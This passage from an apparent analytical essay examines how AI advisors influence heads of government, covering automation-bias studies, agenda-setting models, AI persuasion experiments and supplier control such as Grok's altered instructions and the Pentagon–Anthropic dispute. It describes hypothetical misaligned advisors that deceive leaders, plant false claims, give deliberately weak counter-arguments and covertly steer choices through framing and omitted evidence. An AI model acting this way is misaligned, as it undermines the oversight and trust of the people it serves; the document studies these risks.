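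This is probably because even a flattering answer contained facts and objections that people hadn't considered. On questions with a correct answer, the AI made people slightly more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect weakened, and people's choices were no longer clearly different from those of people without AI. So sycophancy did influence decisions, but at normal levels the information outweighed it. However, the participants had formed their leanings only a minute earlier and had nothing to lose by abandoning them, unlike a president who has defended a tariff for ten years.

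People do not simply want an AI advisor to agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of AI advisors on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The most popular advisor, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take the promotion because the money would help the children. Participants only chose an advisor, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed its advice. The share who wanted none of the advisors rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

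Some real conversations show much more extreme deference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few later regretted it. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

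Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. That potential was concentrated in areas like relationships, which are very different from fiscal policy. But users gave the conversations that showed it a thumbs-up more often than average. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people welcome flattery about a quarrel but not about a stock forecast. In any case, a leader's satisfaction with an AI advisor is weak evidence that it is advising well.

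Many AI models now display a series of reasoning steps before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display invites deference because it resembles a person thinking a problem through, although the steps may not match the process that produced the answer. They would discourage people from asking a model to explain its outputs at all. They did not test their claim in an experiment, and there is a little evidence against it. Participants in the pension study who saw a short explanation with the recommended portfolio followed the recommendation no more closely than those who did not, though a long display of apparent deliberation may have more effect. Hiding the reasons still seems a poor remedy for governments, because a minister who saw none would have little basis for challenging the advice.

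### People with authority

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), an early study of officials, found less automation bias than many people feared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands about decisions on teachers' jobs. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. In a sample of 904 people, participants followed the advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants.

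The civil servants may have been unusually careful. A scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases had broken shortly before that experiment, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it made officials more alert. The effect of such a scandal might fade.

Judges often overrule algorithms, but most do it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a weaker judge gains from overrides only by knowing when to make them.

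Radiologists relied too much on AI advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested readings of breast scans, told them that the suggestions came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The most experienced radiologists judged 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and fewer than half when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Even experts who could see the scan themselves often adopted a mistake that they would normally have avoided.

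Executives made better predictions after talking with colleagues than after consulting an AI. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with each other, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked with each other became more cautious. The study covered only one company's share price over a short period, so caution may have helped by chance.

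### Future officers

Military officers are especially relevant because they may have seconds to judge an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to algorithms. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A president who has used a chatbot for a few months could well be among the most prone.

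Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had at most ten seconds to identify a plane by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

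The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the advisor had been tested extensively, which is a good reason to trust it. Whether the advisor was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' behavior, but they can't prove it, because cadets volunteer for the army, had more experience with AI to begin with, and took the test three years after the public did.

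Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust, but that figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their count of 516 trials for the cadets roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If those rounds were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

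Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So the better an AI advisor is, the less likely a leader is to catch its occasional mistakes, which matters especially if the advisor is superhuman.

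### Experts who thought the judgment was theirs

Decisions about bail, breast scans and aircraft have correct answers, at least in principle, but much of the work behind a policy recommendation involves choices that don't, such as how to measure success. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 professional analysts on choices like these in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. They worked with Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote code and offered opinions.

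The analysts faced four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Unknown to them, a coin flip had decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

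The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could have been chance. But its four opinions about method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion without persuading anyone of it directly. An official who concentrated on the recommendation and left the method to the AI would miss that influence.

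Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A minister who asked such an analyst for an independent opinion might get the AI's opinion without either of them knowing.

The trial was small, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect this large is unlikely to disappear for that reason. The analysts were not necessarily foolish to follow the agent. They had good reasons to use it, and either option was defensible, so they lost nothing obvious by agreeing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of the analyses done with AI had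 serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, though few analysts worked without AI. A government that banned such agents to protect its officials' independence might get much worse analysis.

Experts can be selective about AI advice as well as deferential to it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists rated an AI's ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true when those ideas resembled their own past work. This may be partly reasonable, since people know more about their own specialities. But a finance minister who has spent a career cutting taxes could likewise favour an AI's proposals for tax cuts over its other proposals.

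### Why presidents may respond differently

Some of the differences between presidents and all these participants would make presidents defer more. Presidents have far more decisions to make and far less time for each. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said his biggest worry is that AI models could "accidentally take over the world". The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes the scenario he had in mind, in which people in authority, including the US president, come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they can't do without it.

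Presidents also rarely see raw advice. Staff choose what reaches them, rewrite it and add a recommendation. A good chief of staff may catch an error that a tired president would miss. But if the staff behave like the 50 analysts, even a president who has never opened a chatbot could often be following AI advice, because it would arrive under the names of trusted aides.

Political rivals, however, give a president a reason to check the AI's advice, because they will criticize one who approves a bad plan. People check machines more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), participants who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. Presidents also have political aims that an experiment would leave out, so a president who kept the shipyard open for the town's sake would seem to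 be ignoring good advice.

Leaders' confidence in their own judgment may matter most in whether they follow AI advice. People who reach the top of politics have usually won by trusting themselves over experts who thought they would lose. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence among the biases that influence leaders' decisions. She argues that leaders of highly personal regimes have more freedom to act on such biases, because institutions and public opinion restrain them less. Such a leader could cite the AI's advice when it supported their plans and ignore it otherwise.

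The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in a Time essay, "What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?" (2026), that AI may also return leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis, even without flattering them. A president who asks how to make sanctions on a country work has already assumed that they can work. A competent AI will list six ways to tighten them, and the president may take the list as confirmation that sanctions were right. A human adviser who repeated the president's views would look like a loyalist, but the same views may seem neutral coming from a machine. Both sides in South Korea's argument over Gemini used its answers in roughly this way.

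Donald Trump's reported use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, illustrates how a leader might use AI advice. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report in the same magazine that Trump spent hours questioning Grok in December 2025. He was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

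Grok's forecast was correct but easy, because Maduro's unpopularity was well known. The harder questions were who would govern Venezuela afterwards and what other countries would do. The account, which relies on unnamed officials, doesn't show whether Trump asked those questions or whether Grok's answer affected his decision. If the answer only made him more confident in a plan he already liked, he learned little from it, but he may still trust Grok more on a later question that it gets wrong.

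AI could also do the reverse of what Yarhi-Milo fears. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that in a crisis an AI could challenge leaders' assumptions, test their preferred strategy for weaknesses, and make sure they had considered the main alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give this some support, since even a sycophantic AI moderated people's views. Park and colleagues' results suggest that leaders would be more open to such a challenge if the AI argued from their own values. For example, it might tell a president who cares about jobs that the tariff will lead to job losses. But somebody has to ask for the challenge, and a president determined to hear good news can reword the question until the AI provides it.

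### What nobody has measured about leaders

A president's record can show no overrides either because the president signs everything the AI recommends or because the AI has learned to recommend what the president already wants. In the first case the AI makes the decisions, and in the second the president makes them with a false sense of having checked them. One leader could also do both, deferring to the AI on fisheries and data standards while looking to it only for approval on war and taxes.

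A remedy for deference can also make stubbornness worse. Frequent warnings that the AI makes mistakes might stop a deferential minister from approving the flood plan with the closed bridge, but they would give a stubborn minister an excuse to ignore every unwelcome forecast. It would be safer to ask both ministers to write down their own view before they see the advice, and to have the AI give the best case for each option. No published study has tested either practice on heads of government.

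No published study has measured how often a head of government changes a decision after AI advice, whether the changes are improvements, or whether the leader can tell afterwards which ideas came from the AI. The experiments were also short. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made ten decisions each, and the analysts worked for about an hour, while the president who signs thirty recommendations a week took three years to stop questioning them. The advisors in these experiments were not superhuman at politics, so nobody knows how a leader would behave after a thousand pieces of advice that were almost always correct.

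Researchers could get closer to an answer without access to a serving president. They could ask former ministers to run a simulated government for several weeks with an AI advisor that was usually right, and plant a few serious mistakes in its advice late in the exercise. Some of the mistakes should support the ministers' known opinions and others should contradict them. Ministers who missed both kinds would be deferring too much to the advisor. If they missed only the mistakes that supported their opinions, they would be accepting advice because they already agreed with it.

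## What power lies in choosing the options and the evidence?

The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial made every choice themselves, yet the agent's opinions about method predicted most of their recommendations. This is agenda-setting power, the influence someone gains by choosing the questions, options and evidence that reach the person who decides. Three well-known models show how large this influence can be. In all three, the leader reasons perfectly, so the influence doesn't depend on laziness or automation bias.

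### One proposal, take it or leave it

Suppose a president wants to spend 50 million dollars on flood defences, and the current budget is 20 million. The president dislikes overspending as much as underspending, so any budget from 20 to 80 million is at least as good as the current one. An advisor that favours 80 million can get it by proposing only that amount, even though the president chooses freely and sensibly. The president is indifferent between 80 million and the current budget, but would prefer 79 million to 20 million.

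Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this model with American school budgets in mind. A school board or superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount that the law sets. The superintendent may sincerely believe that schools deserve more money than voters would choose. An AI whose training made it very cautious about floods could have the same effect.

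The proposer's power depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the president does nothing. If the flood budget were already 40 million, the president would accept at most 60 million, and if it were zero, the president would accept 100 million. Romer and Rosenthal treated the fallback as outside the proposer's control. But an AI that writes the brief also describes the fallback to the president. If an exaggerated forecast makes a budget of 20 million look as bad as one of 10 million, the president will accept 90 million.

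Rosenthal (2012) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A president can usually send a plan back and ask for one that costs 50 million. But a president who gets thirty recommendations a week can't send many back, and near a deadline must accept or reject a single proposal as it stands.

A finished draft is also hard to refuse. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI drafting with the paperwork of China's Ming emperors. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule directly, which left him with more documents than one person could handle. Officials called grand secretaries came to attach a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Niu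 argues that AI drafts will become decisions in the same way, because approving a draft is much quicker than working out an alternative.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that human oversight can become a rubber stamp when the machine frames the decision, chooses the alternatives and sets the default. They admit that nobody knows how common this is, because most studies measure what people intend or report rather than what they do.

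### Truthful tests that favour approval

An advisor can also steer a leader by choosing which facts to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who decides which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The example works the same way for an advisor reporting to a president on a set of transport projects.

Suppose 30 of 100 proposed projects are good, nobody yet knows which, and the president approves any project that is at least 50% likely to be good. Without more information, the president rejects them all. A perfect test would lead to 30 approvals. An advisor that favours building can get more projects approved by using a softer test, which all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones pass. Each of the 60 projects that pass is then 50% likely to be good, so the president approves them all.

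The test doesn't help the president make more correct decisions, even though the advisor hasn't lied and the president may know exactly how the test works and why the advisor chose it. With the test, the president makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, approving 30 good projects and rejecting 40 bad ones. Rejecting every project would also have given 70 correct decisions, and a perfect test would have given 100.

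Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that any scheme of this kind has an equivalent in which the advisor recommends an action and the leader always follows it. A leader who never overrides the advisor may therefore be rational and still serve the advisor's ends.

For an AI advisor, the "test" would be a set of choices about method, such as which forecast of passenger numbers to use or which foreign railways to compare. In the model, the advisor can't hide or distort a result once it has one. An AI that could do so unnoticed would find it easier to mislead the president, although a president who suspected this would trust its results less.

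The president's standard of proof greatly affects how many decisions are correct. If the president could credibly commit to approving only projects that are 75% likely to succeed, the advisor would have to design a stricter test. Forty projects would pass, 30 of them good, and the president would make 90 correct decisions. If the standard fell to 40%, the advisor could win 75 approvals, and the president would make only 55 correct decisions.

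AI advice may lead people to decide on less evidence. In an experiment with 290 participants, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) compared a system that recommends answers with one that helps people weigh hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

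### Advice from an advisor with a known bias

An advisor has much less power when nobody can check what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed advisor who sends a message to a leader, who knows the advisor's bias and then acts. Suppose the right flood budget is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 million dollars. Only the advisor knows the right figure, and the advisor always favours spending 10 million dollars more.

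If the president took the advisor's figures literally, the advisor would add 10 million to each. The president would learn to subtract 10 million, the advisor would then add 20 million, and soon the president could learn nothing from an exact figure. The president could believe only vague messages, such as "low" or "high", that each cover a range of budgets.

The bias limits how many such messages there can be. Call the whole range of budgets 1, so that the bias, b, is 0.1. To give the advisor no reason to exaggerate at the boundary between two messages, each message must cover a range that is 4b wider than the one below it. With N messages, the extra widths add up to 2N(N−1)b, and they have to fit inside the whole range, so

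2N(N−1)b < 1.

The left side is 0.4 for two messages, which satisfies the inequality, and 1.2 for three, which doesn't. The advisor can therefore say only "low", when the right budget is below 30 million, or "high", when it is above. The president responds with the middle of the range, 15 million or 65 million. When the right budget is exactly 30 million, the advisor favours 40 million, which is equally far from the president's two possible choices, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the president learns nothing.

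In this model, the advisor's bias doesn't raise average spending, which is 50 million, the same as with an unbiased advisor. But the president's caution about the advice makes decisions less accurate. The typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 million, whereas a president who always adopted the advisor's favourite figure would be wrong by only 10 million each time. On these assumptions, a president does better by adopting that figure than by discounting what the advisor says, as long as the bias is below about 29 million. Even a president who knows the advisor is biased can therefore have a good reason to hand over the decision.

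The least safe assumption about an AI advisor is that the leader knows its bias. The AI's developers may not know the size or direction of the bias, which could differ between advice on floods and advice on taxes. A president who wrongly believed that the AI was unbiased would accept every figure and overspend by 10 million each time.

### What reaches the desk

An AI that answers from a government's files often starts by searching them. It converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, picks the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and writes its answer from those. Niu argues that this search can leave out documents with an unusual view of the subject, even if no one censors them.

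He compares this with the Tang dynasty, several centuries before the Ming, when emperors used palace eunuchs to get orders to their generals faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. Even an accurate report of famine could not affect the decision to start a military campaign if it reached the emperor after he had approved the campaign. An AI that sorts a president's papers could have similar power, and the UAE's system, which assesses bills for both the ministerial council and the Cabinet, is already close to that position.

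Summaries can change a document's slant. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in about 15% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Slanted AI summaries influence readers, but not by much. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms moved readers' attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on support for policies was smaller, and close to zero for summaries that stressed benefits. Readers may not notice this influence. In *First Impressions*, a study of Amazon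 reviews by Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), participants said they preferred the reviews themselves and often underestimated how much the AI summary had affected them.

Niu also looked for signs that digital administration hides failures. Across ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, a country was less likely to have any publicly recorded AI failure in a given year after its online government services had improved. This is weak evidence of hiding, because the sample is tiny and, as Niu acknowledges, countries with better administration may simply have fewer failures.

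### How much AI conversation changes minds

A leader can question an AI advisor as well as read its briefs, and AI is now better than skilled humans at persuading people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies with members of the British public. Conversations with an AI typically lasted about 14 minutes and moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics and prepared for hours. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

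The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims.

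When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 13 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a president who must decide within the hour would still feel the AI's full effect, and if a president talks to the same AI every day, the effect has little time to fade.

AI can change what people do as well as what they say. In the same research, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

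Tailoring arguments to each listener has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that using personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than one point. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to use facts and evidence had larger effects, but usually made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Whoever trains or instructs an advisor can therefore make it more persuasive, but will probably make it less accurate too.

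An advisor can steer people's choices without openly arguing for an option. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When an ordinary search page put sponsored titles near the top, 22% of people chose one, which is about chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 27% did. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61% chose one, and adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced this only to about 56%. When the chatbot was told to hide its promotion, 41% still chose one, and only 15% of its users reported noticing any bias.

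These results suggest that the order of options matters less than how the AI describes them. But the shoppers could still look at the other books, whereas a president can't consider a plan the AI left out. A president also cares more about a tax than shoppers do about which e-book they get, so the percentages would probably be lower in government.

### Irresistible, or like today's experts?

People who work on AI risk disagree about how persuasive an advisor would be if it were misaligned, meaning that its recommendations served ends other than the leader's. Some think it could convince leaders of almost anything short of the absurd, mainly because leaders would trust it. After hundreds of surprising claims that turned out to be true, a false one would not stand out. Suppose the AI falsely tells a president that the finance minister is hiding losses. The aides who check the claim may use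 the same AI, and the reports they find may also come from it. If the president asks for the case against the claim, the AI may deliberately give a weak one.

Others expect an AI advisor to be about as influential as today's technical experts, who are often biased. Defence specialists, for example, may exaggerate military threats, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. On this view, the danger comes later, if events become so fast or complicated that leaders can't follow them even with help from rival advisors. Leaders would then have to defer to the AI, whether or not it was eloquent.

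No human expert also summarises everything else the leader reads, or advises hundreds of other officials at the same time, as an AI advisor could. Leaders with human experts also still mostly judge for themselves whether an expert is right and what the expert stands to gain.

The experiments favour the more moderate view of what AI can do through conversation alone. AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as some of the world's best debaters did, which is impressive but far from irresistible. But the president who accepts a flood budget of 80 million still thinks 50 million would be best. An advisor that controls the options and the evidence doesn't need to be especially persuasive, so its power depends largely on whether the leader can get them elsewhere.

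### What a leader can do

The simplest defence is to ask for more options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested AI models with instructions to promote sponsored products. When the user added a short request for a comparison, the share of sponsored recommendations from ten open models fell from 47% to 1%. But the advisor still chooses which options to compare. If the president asks for three flood budgets and the AI offers 5, 79 and 95 million, the president will still choose 79 million. It would be better to ask for the best plan at 50 million.

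The president can also improve the fallback. If last year's flood budget automatically rose to 40 million whenever the president approved nothing new, the advisor could get at most 60 million. Similarly, Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, because voters then no longer face the threat of having no school budget.

Checking a sample of an AI's summaries against their sources is a good way to catch repeated distortions. If the AI changes the slant of 15% of its summaries, an aide who checks 20 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one such change. Sampling is much worse at catching a single crucial omission. If one document out of 400 would have changed the decision, a random sample of 20 documents will include it only 5% of the time. Someone other than the AI should draw the sample and include documents that the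 AI left out.

A limit on the length of briefs might also help, since the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But a shorter brief leaves out more, so the AI would have more say over what to omit, even with less room to argue. Several advisors could supply the missing options and evidence, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

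Leaders can set the question themselves, but they may then steer the advisor towards the answer they want. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that AI summaries of legal material included different facts and favoured different sides depending on the role the model was given. Lee and his opponents got usefully different answers from Gemini by asking it different questions. A president who asks for the best plan at 50 million may never learn that 50 million is too little to protect the largest town. If the president states only the aim, such as protecting every town from the worst flood in a century, the AI chooses the budget. The president could ask both questions in separate conversations and have an engineer explain any large gap between the answers.

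## Who controls the advisor?

An AI advisor that chooses the options and evidence a leader sees can steer the leader, but somebody else may be steering the AI. Suppose an AI recommends that the president give data centres cheap electricity. The company that supplies the AI may have trained it to favour AI companies. Or the president may have promised the subsidy to a donor and had an aide instruct the AI to support it, so that the recommendation would look independent to parliament. Or nobody may have intended the result, and the AI may favour more computing power because of an accident in its training. The brief could be identical in all three cases, but real authority would lie with the supplier in the first, the president in the second and the AI in the third.

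A supplier that can slant the AI's advice could influence a government without winning an election or even meeting the president. If it sold the same model to forty governments, a small slant in every forecast about AI regulation could benefit it greatly. A leader gains power from an AI mainly when other people can't use it or question it. The AI itself would hold real authority if its recommendations regularly led to outcomes that neither the supplier nor the leader had chosen, whether or not it wanted power in any human sense.

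### From training to withdrawal of service

People can influence an AI advisor at several points:

- Training shapes what the model knows and which answers it tends to give. The supplier controls it, and a customer can usually find a slant only by testing.
- Written behaviour rules describe how the model should act, such as whether it may help with surveillance. Some suppliers publish these rules and train the model on them, but it may not always follow them.
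- Hidden instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the software puts in front of each question. Users don't normally see it. The supplier can write it, and so can the contractor or ministry that sets up the system.
- Approved sources limit the evidence, as in the UAE Cabinet's system. The customer usually chooses them.
- Updates replace one model with another, so a government's tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.
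- Access can end. The supplier may withdraw the service or forbid some uses of it, and a company that owns the data centre may be able to do the same.

Less visible kinds of control may be more dangerous than obvious ones. A president would notice within minutes if the advisor stopped working, but might never notice that training had made its advice slightly too optimistic about data centres. Public officials can also misuse these controls, so the charges against senior staff at the agency that built Albania's Diella are a warning to governments that plan to build their own advisors.

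### Grok's instructions in 2025

Hidden instructions caused repeated trouble at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users got its chatbot, Grok, to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May, Grok started answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI, someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, California time. xAI then published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update, which was live for 16 hours, included an instruction not to worry about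 offending people and made Grok echo extremist posts. Six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

That month, people testing the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison could find no instruction to do this. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its maker and had searched for the company's or Musk's views so that its answers would match them. The owner of an AI company could therefore influence the advice a government receives without asking anyone to arrange it, and an auditor who read the model's instructions would find nothing wrong.

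These incidents also suggest that xAI's control was loose, since one person could change the answers that millions of people received. The public noticed quickly because Grok was answering in public and some of the answers were grotesque, including praise for Hitler. A slant in a cabinet AI advisor's brief on wages would be harder to notice, because it would be subtler and the brief might have only twenty readers, all bound to secrecy.

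### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is over restrictions that the company openly placed on its product. The Pentagon was using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In February, Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 3 March he declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

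The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a memorandum, the Pentagon called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic also couldn't see what officers asked Claude, so the limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

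On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Anthropic had said it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In their view, the company's intentions didn't matter, even if noble, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive acts such as sabotage, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms.

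The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings, because a supplier may have no power over the model a government already runs but a great deal over the next one. The government can keep the old version, though its advice will soon be worse than what others get from newer models. The government can also test each new version before using it, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but tests are better at catching refusals than a slight slant in the advice.

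The majority was right that a supplier has this influence, but every supplier of advanced AI has it, so it can't explain why only one of them was a risk. Anthropic differed from the others in saying no. Openly stated limits are the easiest kind of supplier control for a government to deal with, because the government knows about them and can use another supplier. If suppliers learn that they can lose all their defence business by stating a limit, they may stop stating limits, which doesn't make hidden influence any less likely.

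The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a government at war should not need a company's permission to act. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Lazar's objection to Google and Apple, that a decision about contact tracing belonged to public health authorities, seems to apply here. But one of the limits protected Americans from surveillance by their own government, and Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Citizens might reasonably want someone outside the government to be able to refuse. It would be better for Congress to put such limits into law, which would bind the president without leaving the choice to a company.

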